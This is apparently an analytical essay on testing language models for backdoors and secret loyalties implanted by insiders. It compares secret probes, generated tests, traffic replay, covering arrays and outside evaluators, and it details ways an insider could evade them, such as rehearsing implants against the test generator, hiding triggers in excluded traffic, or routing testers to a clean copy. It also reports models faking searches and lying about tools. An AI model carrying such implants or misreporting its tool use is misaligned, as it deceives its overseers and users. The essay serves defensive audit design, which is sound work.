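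Interpreting the results is harder. Suppose the payload appears in 40% of conversations for the right pair, as it did in the largest model, and the auditor investigates any pair with at least eight suspicious conversations out of 20. The right pair would miss that threshold about 42% of the time. If a clean model gives a loyal-looking answer in 20% of conversations, about 320 of the 10,000 pairs would reach the threshold by chance, compared with about four if the rate is 10%.

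A second round can remove most of these false alarms. Running 200 new conversations for each of the 320 pairs takes 64,000 more conversations, and 200 per pair is easily enough to distinguish 40% from 20%. To avoid discarding the right pair in the first round, the auditor could lower the threshold and run a larger second round. More rounds don't help if the right condition or principal is missing from the lists.

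An auditor could also try candidate principals alone. At level 4, 150 answers per model produced between five and nine correct descriptions of the loyalty, so applying the same techniques to 200 names would take 30,000 answers. The auditor would then have to pick out the few correct descriptions from the false loyalties in the model's answers about the other 199 people. In the three models with diluted training data, the same number of answers produced at most one correct description.

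### How a secret set wears out

An insider can learn something about the secret probes each time a developer reports a result from them. If a candidate with a particular implant fails, at least one probe probably meets the implant's condition. If it passes, the same implant will probably pass again. An insider who tried one condition after another, each with a 1% chance of being met by any given probe, would need about 20 attempts on average to get an implant past the same 300 probes. The failures would have to look like ordinary bugs, or someone would investigate.

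Reusing a test set can also make its scores misleading when the team is honest. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from data with random labels. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, and keeps only the variables that seem to predict the label in both sets. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such data. But with 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the variables.

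Dwork and colleagues also give a simple bound on the damage from such leaks. Suppose any candidate chosen in advance has a chance β of passing the secret probes. If the insider has received one of N possible sequences of reports, the candidate they build in response is one of at most N, so its chance of passing is at most Nβ.

For a 1% implant and 300 probes, β is 4.9%. After four pass-or-fail verdicts, N is 16 and the bound is 78%. After five, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, since the simpler strategy takes 20 attempts, but a developer can plan for it by starting with more probes. Each verdict doubles N, and about 70 extra probes offset that by halving β. A set of about 1,000 probes would still have a 95% chance of catching a 1% implant after ten earlier verdicts.

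| What the release team learns each time | Possible reports | Extra probes needed per report |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | About 70 |
| Pass, or the topic with the most failures out of 200 | 201 | About 530 |
| The number of failures among 1,000 probes | 1,001 | About 690 |
| Which individual probes failed | 2 to the power of the number of probes | No number is enough |

Reporting the result of each probe leaks the most information. Each added probe doubles the number of possible reports but lowers β by only 1%, so adding probes never offsets the leak. If the report includes the text of the failed prompts, the insider can read them.

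Developers can reveal less about the probes by limiting the number of failures they report. Dwork and colleagues' method SparseValidate answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set and stops after a fixed number of failures. Twenty verdicts can form more than a million sequences, but only 211 of these contain two failures or fewer. A developer who retires the set at the second failure would therefore need about 830 probes, rather than about 1,680, to keep the 95% guarantee after 20 verdicts.

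### Reusable holdouts and leaderboards

Thresholdout, the main method in the same paper, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst asks for the average of some score, and the program computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns only the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with more noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

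With high probability, every answer is guaranteed to be close to the true average, even if the analyst chose each question after seeing earlier answers. This guarantee requires that the examples be independent and random, and that the training average be misleading on only a limited number of questions. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of misleading ones can grow only about as fast as the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, treats this as a limitation.

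The theorem is hard to use with only a few hundred probes. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, its constants require about 14 million examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and looser settings worked in their simulation with 10,000 examples. The method also estimates averages, which a payload in one message per million barely changes. Estimating an average to within one in a million takes on the order of a trillion examples.

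Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a similar problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on hidden labels. They showed that an entrant can climb the leaderboard without learning anything, by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that score better than chance, and taking a majority vote among them. In their simulation, the majority vote scored much better than chance on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

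Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism gives an entrant a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They prove that the leaderboard score stays close to the true quality of the best submission so far. In the worst case, the error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while on an ordinary leaderboard it grows with the square root of that number.

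A developer can borrow the idea of reporting less, but the Ladder itself would make a poor release test. Its guarantee covers the best submission, but a release decision depends on the latest one. A candidate that does worse than an earlier version receives the earlier version's score, so the release team would never learn that the model had got worse.

Secret probes offer less protection when someone can pool the feedback given to different teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one entrant uses M accounts, the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to M. Product teams that test against the same secret probes are in a similar position, since an insider may see all their results. Ten verdicts for each of five teams should therefore count as 50.

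### Reporting, retiring and replacing probes

Random probes don't need any of this machinery if the developer replaces them every time. That would be too expensive in many sciences, and *The reusable holdout* describes collecting a fresh holdout set as very costly, though the only safe approach known before its own method. But a service with 100 million messages a day has plenty of fresh data. Once the candidate is final, the developer can draw 300 new messages and run both the candidate and the approved version on them, so the comparison doesn't depend on old results. Earlier reports then give no information about which messages will be drawn next, and the used probes can join the regular suite afterward.

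Targeted probes are harder to replace because someone has to think of each scenario. For these, the developer should decide in advance how many verdicts a set can support, count verdicts from all teams toward that limit, and retire the set when it reaches the limit. The release team should normally be told only whether the candidate passed.

Engineers who have to fix a failure will usually need to see the prompt. The developer can give it to them, treat that probe as public and add it to the regular suite. A paraphrase is a poor replacement because anyone who saw the original knows which principal and situation it tests. A new scenario, preferably about a different principal, restores more of the lost secrecy.

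Replacing the probes at each release also gives the developer another chance to catch an implant that earlier sets missed. If an implant activates on one message in 10,000 and stays in the model through 24 releases, a fresh set of 300 random probes has a 3% chance of catching it at each release, and the 24 sets together have about a 51% chance. An unchanged set that missed it at the first release would probably miss it at all the others. For the one-in-a-million implant, 24 fresh sets raise the chance from 0.03% to only 0.7%.

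## Randomized test generation

Testing the final candidate on 300 fresh messages is a simple case of a broader method, in which a program generates new test prompts for every release. Again, only the drawn prompts have to be secret, and they must be drawn after the model is final.

### Freezing the candidate before the draw

The developer first freezes the candidate by recording a checksum of its weights and system prompt. Someone outside the release team then draws a random seed, a number that determines every random choice the test generator makes. The generator turns the seed into prompts, the candidate answers them, and a test oracle judges the answers, either on their own or by comparing them with the approved version's answers. Anyone who has the seed and the same generator can reproduce the prompts.

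If an insider learns the seed before the freeze, the generated prompts are just another known suite. Computing the seed from the candidate is also risky. Suppose the developer derives it from the candidate's checksum and generates 10,000 prompts. An implant that activates on one prompt in 2,000 has a 0.7% chance of passing. But the insider can change an unimportant digit in the weights, which produces a new checksum and a new set of prompts, and repeat this in private until the implant passes, which would take about 150 attempts on average. The implant would then be exposed to 50,000 messages a day. Taking the seed from an outside source after the freeze prevents this, as long as a failed candidate can't be retested with another seed.

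The insider can still test an implant in advance by running a copy of the generator with other seeds. If the implant never activates on a million of these private prompts, then by the rule of three its activation rate under that generator is below 3 in a million. An official test of 10,000 prompts would then have at most about a 3% chance of catching it. The insider has learned which contexts the generator rarely or never produces, without having seen the official prompts. If those contexts make up 2% of real traffic, an implant confined to them can reach 2 million messages a day and pass with any seed.

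### Replaying recent traffic

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, takes its prompts from real conversations. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company picks user messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to that point, and has the candidate model write the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. After the release, the same graders count the known kinds in real traffic so the company can check its forecasts.

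The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service.

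In OpenAI's labeling experiment, GPT-5.2 judged replayed traffic about as realistic as real traffic, so an implant that activates only when a message doesn't look like a test would have little information to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. But a difference between the replay software and the live service could still reveal the test if it changes the model's input.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, that limit is 500 payloads a day, five times as many as the implant in the running example produces. The limit is higher for behaviors that nobody has thought to count. Williams and colleagues calculated that an audit of about 700,000 answers could rule out new misbehaviors with rates above 2.86 per 100,000, or 2,860 payloads a day, if it always detected a misbehavior that occurred at least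 ten times.

The audit may not be that reliable. The evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that behavior was fairly common. If the assumption did hold, lowering the threshold to one in a million would take about 20 million answers, or just under five hours of the service's traffic.

Running more replays can't test traffic that the sampler leaves out. The main study excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the model. It also excluded conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Before the tests, software removed account identifiers and other identifying details.

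There are good privacy and technical reasons for these exclusions, but an insider can use them as a list of places to hide an implant. An implant that activates only when a user uploads a contract would never activate in this sample, however common such uploads are. If an implant depends on the user's employer, removing the employer's name may also remove the condition that activates it. Developers could insert invented names and employers into the replayed conversations, but they would have to guess which ones would activate an implant.

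Replaying an AI agent's work is harder because its tools read and change outside systems. In a separate test on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown pairs of real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6%. A simulator with these aids is also more likely to return the real server names that trigger some implants.

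Outside auditors usually can't get private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. WildChat is still useful for forecasting ordinary misbehavior, but anyone can download it. An insider could therefore test an implant on the whole collection before release and know in advance how it would behave on any random sample.

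### Covering combinations of fields

Replayed traffic contains few examples of rare combinations, but combinatorial testing produces them deliberately. Suppose testers describe each prompt by six fields, such as date, language and topic, with ten values per field, which gives a million possible combinations. A covering array of strength two is a set of tests in which every pair of values from any two fields appears at least once. Any two fields have 100 pairs of values, and each test can contain only one of them, so the array needs at least 100 tests.

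| Fields covered together | Combinations that must appear | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 100 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Real arrays are often larger than these minimums. According to the US standards agency NIST, their size grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where v is the number of values per field, n is the number of fields and t is the strength. An array might still cover every four-field combination with not many more than 10,000 tests, whereas random generation would need about 150,000 for a 95% chance of doing so.

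Combinatorial testing assumes that interactions among a few factors cause most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. NIST has good evidence for this in ordinary software. One or two factors usually caused the failures it studied, and it has seen none that involved more than six. But an insider decides how many factors an implant requires, so if the testers use an array of strength four, the insider can make the condition depend on five or six fields.

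An array of 10,000 tests covers 1% of the possible conditions that require one value in each of the six fields, the same as 10,000 random prompts in the running example. It covers about 10% of five-field conditions. If the array never changes, the insider can look up which combinations it omits. Testers can prevent this by using the new seed to shuffle the values within each field.

*M³-Test* (2026), which applies these methods to models that answer questions about images, notes that "the factorization determines the guarantee". This means an array covers only the fields and values that testers listed. If the list has ten companies and the implant targets an eleventh, an array of any strength will miss it.

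### Hardware Trojans

Chip designers face a similar threat from hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tested covering arrays against Trojans in a simulated circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. Each of their main Trojans monitored eight bits of the 128-bit key. When those bits matched a chosen pattern, the circuit encrypted instead of decrypting, or the reverse.

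An attacker can choose among about 366 trillion eight-bit trigger patterns, and an array of 17,544 tests contains all of them. In the reported results, this array activated every eight-bit Trojan at least 43 times. The smaller arrays of strength two and three, with 11 and 37 tests, rarely activated one.

These triggers are not very rare, despite the 366 trillion possibilities. Any particular eight-bit pattern appears in one random key in 256, so 17,544 random keys should contain it about 69 times. In direct comparisons, random tests did about as well as the array. They activated four eight-bit Trojans 62 to 82 times each, while the array activated them 43 to 142 times. The advantage of the array is that it guarantees coverage of every pattern. With 720 tests, the arrays covered all 347 billion six-bit patterns, but a random set of the same size missed about 4.3 million.

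A trigger as rare as the one in the running example would need about 20 bits, and an array that covered every 20-bit pattern would need more than a million tests. Voyiatzis and colleagues assume that attackers use only a few bits, because a more complex trigger needs extra circuitry that ordinary chip testing can reveal. This limit doesn't apply to language models, because a model can learn a trigger of 20 random letters without gaining any new parts.

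In a hardware example from *DETERRENT* (2022), a tester who doesn't know which rare signals form the trigger needs up to 20 million tests to guarantee activation. *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* says statistical test generation is unsuitable for extremely rare triggers and uses a mathematical solver to construct the inputs instead. Nobody has a comparable way to solve for the trigger of a large language model.

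*COVERT* (2026) generates tests for processors whose design the tester can't inspect. It identifies rare events in a similar processor with a known design and uses language models to write programs that should cause them. On two other processors, it achieved more than 80% trigger coverage for the rarest 5% of events. A model developer could use what triggers unusual behavior in one model to write tests for another. This would help find quirks the two models share, but the condition an insider chooses for an implanted behavior need not resemble anything in the other model.

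The strongest guarantees also depend on the type of trigger. SBA Research (2022), an Austrian security institute, describes a method that, under specific assumptions, is guaranteed to find every combinational Trojan (one whose trigger depends only on the current input) with a trigger up to a chosen length. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015) also discusses "time-bomb" Trojans, which activate after a counter runs out, and lists designing tests for them as an open problem. An implant that activates only after a long conversation is similarly difficult to test for.

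### Checking pairs of answers

Generated prompts don't come with correct answers. One solution is metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). A tester systematically changes a prompt and checks whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should. Alteron's check that a typo doesn't affect a label works this way. Once someone has written a rule for how a change should affect the answer, software can apply it to millions of generated prompt pairs.

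The rule can expose an implant only if one prompt in the pair meets the activation condition and the other doesn't. Suppose a model gives bad tax advice to employees of one bank. If the tester rewords the question but leaves the employer in the system prompt, both answers contain the same bad advice and the pair passes. If the tester changes the employer and keeps the question, the answers differ.

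If a prompt has six fields, a tester can generate one prompt and six variants, each changing a different field. This is especially useful when the condition requires several features together, because changing any one of them turns off the implanted behavior. But the method works only if the original prompt or one of its variants meets the whole condition.

Many of the reported differences will be false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 violations, of which about 60% were real errors. In a test for implants, most of the real errors would probably be ordinary bugs, and reviewers would have to pick out the few that were implanted.

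### Auditing agents

An auditing agent such as Petri can hold long conversations, imitate tools and follow up on suspicious answers, so it reaches some contexts that a list of single questions does not. For example, an implant that stays inactive until the tenth turn could activate in every 15-turn audit.

This depth reduces the number of different scenarios a tester can run. A tester who can sample 4,000 answers could run 4,000 single prompts or 200 audits of 20 turns each. After 4,000 clean random prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,300 for the rate of detectable payloads. After 200 clean audits, the limit is one scenario in 67. Long audits are therefore a good choice when the tester suspects that a condition depends on conversation length or tool use, but a poor way to search for one particular company among thousands.

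The agent also needs some direction about what to look for. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes Bloom, one such tool, as measuring how often and how severely a behavior specified in advance appears across generated scenarios. Petri had weak results on the narrow secret loyalty before the researchers named both the condition and the politician, which suggests that current agents are better at checking for a suspected behavior than at forming the suspicion themselves.

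*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated test cases for AI agents that use tools and compared the unsafe behavior they revealed with safety rules derived from existing benchmarks. In two environments, increasing the number of test cases from 10 to 100 revealed a wider range of unsafe behavior, but each additional case contributed less. The paper concludes that complete coverage is unattainable in practice.

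When new findings become scarce, a tester can use the Good–Turing formula to estimate the chance that the next test will show something new. The estimate is the share of tests whose finding has appeared only once. If 1,000 audits include 20 topics that each came up once, the next audit has about a 2% chance of introducing a new topic. But this estimate covers only topics the agent can choose. If the agent never writes about mining licenses, an implant triggered by a mining license does not affect the estimate.

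Using several agents with different instructions would widen the range of tests and make rehearsal more work for an insider. The gain could be modest if the agents are built on similar models, because they may all overlook the same subjects. Similarly, the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs.

### Searching for rare behavior

A search method uses a model's earlier answers to choose which inputs to try next. Eshra and colleagues designed RareTrap to measure behaviors too rare for ordinary sampling. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs and a numerical score for how severe each answer is.

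RareTrap starts with up to 1,000 random prompts and scores the severity of the answers. It keeps the 100 most severe answers and makes small random changes to the numbers that generated their prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as severe as the least severe of the 100. This produces 900 new prompts, and the process repeats with a higher threshold. Each completed round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. If three rounds are complete and a quarter of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.25, or one in 4,000.

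In one experiment, RareTrap estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. It raised the length threshold from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and finally 6,000. After 3,700 queries, it estimated the probability at 2.3 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. On the same schedule, RareTrap would need about 5,500 queries for a one-in-a-million behavior, while random sampling would need 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

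This saving depends on severity rising gradually toward the failure. The assumption is reasonable for the two behaviors Eshra and colleagues tested, excessively long answers and repetitive ones, because both come in degrees. The severity of an implanted behavior may not rise gradually.

Kaneko's conjunctions resemble a combination lock with six dials that gives no sign until all six digits are right. With ten digits on each dial, opening it can take a million tries. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, a person could solve the dials one at a time and open the lock in at most 60 tries.

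Suppose a tester uses RareTrap with answer length as the score, and the implant makes the model write a very long answer when a message names a particular company. Until a prompt names that company, the longest answers will be long for unrelated reasons, and the search will move toward prompts similar to the ones that produced them. If each of the 5,500 queries still has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the condition, the search has about a 0.5% chance of finding the implant. Srivastava's result for testers who adapt to earlier answers gives the same limit when a random rule determines the condition.

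A score that only records whether the payload appeared works no better, because all 1,000 initial answers would probably score zero, leaving no "most severe" tenth to keep. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates and that RareTrap does not yet correct for this.

RareTrap's prompts are also very different from normal messages. A formula turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small language model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing the small model with another changed some probability estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore say the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in deployment.

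This kind of search could still find an implant with a fuzzy condition if part of the trigger raises the score slightly. A score that reflects progress toward the condition would also help, but the tester would need a good guess about the condition to choose one.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a rare answer to a given prompt. They first make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the copy and correct for the difference in probability. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer in the estimate.

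The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It could help with an implant that rarely fires even when its condition is present. If the payload appears in one in 10,000 answers to a matching prompt, ordinary reruns would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it.

But as with ordinary reruns, the tester must already have the matching prompt. Making the unsafe copy also requires access to the weights and examples of the unwanted behavior, so a tester who doesn't know the payload can't use the method to test for it specifically.

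### When a biased answer passes

A generated prompt can meet the condition and trigger the implanted behavior, and the test can still pass. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling correct results from incorrect ones the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the expected answer may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

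The AES researchers avoided this problem by comparing each output with that of a trusted version of the program. AES has exactly one correct output for each input and key, so any difference proved that something was wrong. Without a trusted version, testers can compare several programs written for the same job. Simos compared four programs that check the digital certificates used for secure connections. A set of 1,670 combinatorial tests exposed six disagreements, and the half million randomly assembled certificates he used for comparison exposed eight.

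Comparing a candidate language model with the approved version is less conclusive, because a legitimate update also changes many answers. Williams and colleagues report that the measured rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either model. An implant that doubled such a rate could easily be mistaken for a side effect of retraining.

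A small statistical bias is even harder to find. In the earlier supplier example, an implant raises one supplier's share of recommendations from 50% to 60% for certain customers. If testers know which customers to check, about 390 answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If those customers account for only 1% of the test prompts, the supplier's overall share rises from 50% to 50.1%, and testers who look only at that share need about 3.9 million answers from each version for the same chance of detecting it.

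Making the condition ten times rarer multiplies the required sample by 100, because the difference in the overall rate becomes ten times smaller and the required sample grows with the inverse square of that difference. For an obvious payload, the required sample grows only tenfold.

Testers can do much better by breaking the results down by field. With six fields of ten values each, they can compare the two versions separately for each of the 60 values, and every test contributes to six of these comparisons. The table shows how many answers each version must give for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 60%, with a stricter significance level to account for the number of comparisons.

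| Fields in the condition | Groups to compare | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 million |
| 4 | 150,000 | 17 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 1.9 billion |

A suite of about the usual size could therefore find a bias that depends on one listed value, and a large developer could run enough tests to check conditions with three or even four fields. But these figures apply only if every prompt asks for a supplier and the oracle records which one the model recommends. If the oracle checks only that the recommended supplier exists and fits the customer's budget, the biased model could pass all 17 million tests.

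## Tests kept from the release team

A secret probe or a freshly drawn seed helps only if the people who could alter the model can't also read the tests, change the results or swap the model afterward. Developers can try to ensure this by splitting the work among people who don't answer to one another. The problem resembles custody of evidence in a criminal case, where police must show who held an item at each stage.

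### Five jobs to separate

| Job | What one person could do alone | What would make it take two |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Leave out the contexts that activate an implant | Two authors write separate sets and don't see each other's |
| Running the tests | Report the approved version's answers as the candidate's | A colleague reruns part of the set on a clean copy of the candidate |
| Reading prompts and results | Rework an implant until it passes, or give the prompts to someone who can | The prompts stay encrypted until two people unlock them for a run |
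| Waiving a failure | Dismiss a payload as a known bug | Someone outside the release team must also sign, with a written reason |
| Confirming the shipped weights | Replace the file after the test | The tester and the deployment team each check the file |

A dishonest author only has to leave out the probes that would trigger the implant, and that omission is hard to notice in a set of 1,000. But if a second author wrote half of the probes, and those 500 resemble real traffic, they have a 99% chance of exposing an implant that activates on 1% of messages. A dishonest person who runs the tests has more to hide, because the same implant would produce about ten payloads in 1,000 answers. A colleague who reruns a random quarter of the prompts has a 94% chance of reproducing at least one of those payloads.

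Nobody should control the tester's settings when their own work is under test, the way the XZ Utils maintainer did. The release team also shouldn't be able to waive a failure alone, because a deadline gives even honest managers a reason to do so. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluations may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions.

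The best argument for giving at least one of the five jobs to someone outside the company is that requiring two signatures offers no protection if one executive can give orders to both signers.

### How tests leak through the developer's servers

An outside tester usually sends prompts to a model that runs on the developer's servers. Developers commonly log this traffic to fix faults and catch misuse, and any employee who can read the logs can see a secret test the first time someone uses it.

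An insider who reads the probes after the developer has frozen the candidate can't change that candidate's result, but can prepare for the next test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. Early testing is useful, but an assessor who sends the same 300 probes to both versions gives an insider time to read them and adjust the implant. The chance of catching a 1% implant in the final version could then fall from 95% to zero. The assessor should keep a separate set of probes for the final candidate.

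An insider who controls the servers may not even need to read the prompts. If every test comes from one account, the insider could send that account's requests to a clean copy of the model and everyone else's to the altered one. A tester can make this harder after release by using several ordinary accounts, so that the tests are mixed with millions of other messages, but before release there is little other traffic.

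The developer can promise not to log the tester's prompts, but the tester can't check the logging setting, and the employee who manages it might be the insider. A better arrangement requires two people to change the setting and keeps a record of who has read the logs, stored where the server administrators can't edit it.

Bringing the testers into the developer's offices doesn't solve this. The nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI. OpenAI will provide the devices and infrastructure, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The people who manage those devices may be able to see the evaluators' notes as well as their prompts, though nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI plans to misuse that access.

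### Matching the tested weights to the shipped weights

A clean result applies only to the file the tester ran. The tester and the deployment team can compare checksums to confirm that they have the same file. But a dishonest engineer could compute the checksum on the right file and then load a different one, so the serving software should check each file as it loads and refuse to load it if the checksum doesn't match. The engineer would then have to alter that software too, and the developer can require a second person to approve any change to it.

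Routine engineering after a test, such as reducing the model's numerical precision or repackaging the file for different chips, also changes the checksum. The tester should therefore test the final packaged version. If that isn't possible, a second person can repeat the conversion from the tested file and confirm that it produces the same result. The check also has to cover the system prompt, where someone made the Grok edit.

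A tester who has only the developer's interface can't compute a checksum of the model file. The tester could send the same prompts to the shipped model and compare the answers, but the prompts would probably miss a rare activation condition. OpenAI's statement that assessors received final launch candidates is useful, but an assessor would need more than a version name to confirm that the public got the same file.

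### Where to run the tests

| Arrangement | Secrecy of the tests | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team with separate managers | Good against the release team, weak against executives and server administrators | Potentially the weights, training data and recent user messages | Staff and computing time |
| Outside evaluator using the developer's interface | Lost at first use if staff can read the logs | Mostly prompts and answers | Lowest for both sides |
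| Outside evaluator running the weights on its own machines | Best, because the developer's staff never receive the prompts | The weights, but perhaps not the live tools or user traffic | Highest, because the evaluator needs suitable chips and must protect the weights from theft |

The last arrangement, in which the evaluator runs the weights, solves the log problem and lets the evaluator compute the checksum, but developers have strong reasons to refuse it. Anthropic gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, but normally doesn't tell them the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Running the weights would reveal much of that architecture to an evaluator.

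A sealed computer in the developer's building could be a compromise. The evaluator would administer it, so employees couldn't read the prompts, and the developer would control its network connection, so the weights couldn't leave. Both sides would need to inspect the machine before sealing it. This would cost more than ordinary interface access, but the evaluator wouldn't need its own data center.

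Outsiders may not get access to customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic doesn't let METR see it, so METR can't draw 300 fresh messages from real traffic. An internal team could draw them while outsiders write the targeted probes, which don't require customer data. Outsiders may also be more willing to include the company's own executives among the possible principals.

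Developers can also test each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's models. An insider at one company would have needed a source at the other to learn the tests in advance. But the exercise looked for tendencies such as flattery and helping with misuse, and it covered models that were already public.

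### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. In its 2025 survey answer, OpenAI listed them, under their earlier names, among the outside groups that help it check "key risks". CAISI is part of NIST. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

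These agreements also allow CAISI to test models after deployment, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. This could help with custody, because government testers could use ordinary accounts to compare the public model's answers with those they saved before release. They would still struggle to find a difference that appears only in rare contexts, and any tests run on the developer's servers would be logged like other users' queries.

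NIST describes the work as national security testing. That could include looking for covert changes by a developer's own staff, such as implanted behaviors, but neither this description nor OpenAI's phrase "key risks" mentions them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first step he proposed was to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

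Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, so fewer people could leak its tests.

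Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.

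Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query intermediate checkpoints and examine relevant code and datasets. This access could help trace an implant after someone has found it. If one checkpoint produces the payload and the previous one doesn't, investigators know roughly when it entered the model and whose work to examine.

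OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. Transluce's staff need its approval, and it decides whether they get more access than the terms allow. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see where it couldn't look. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

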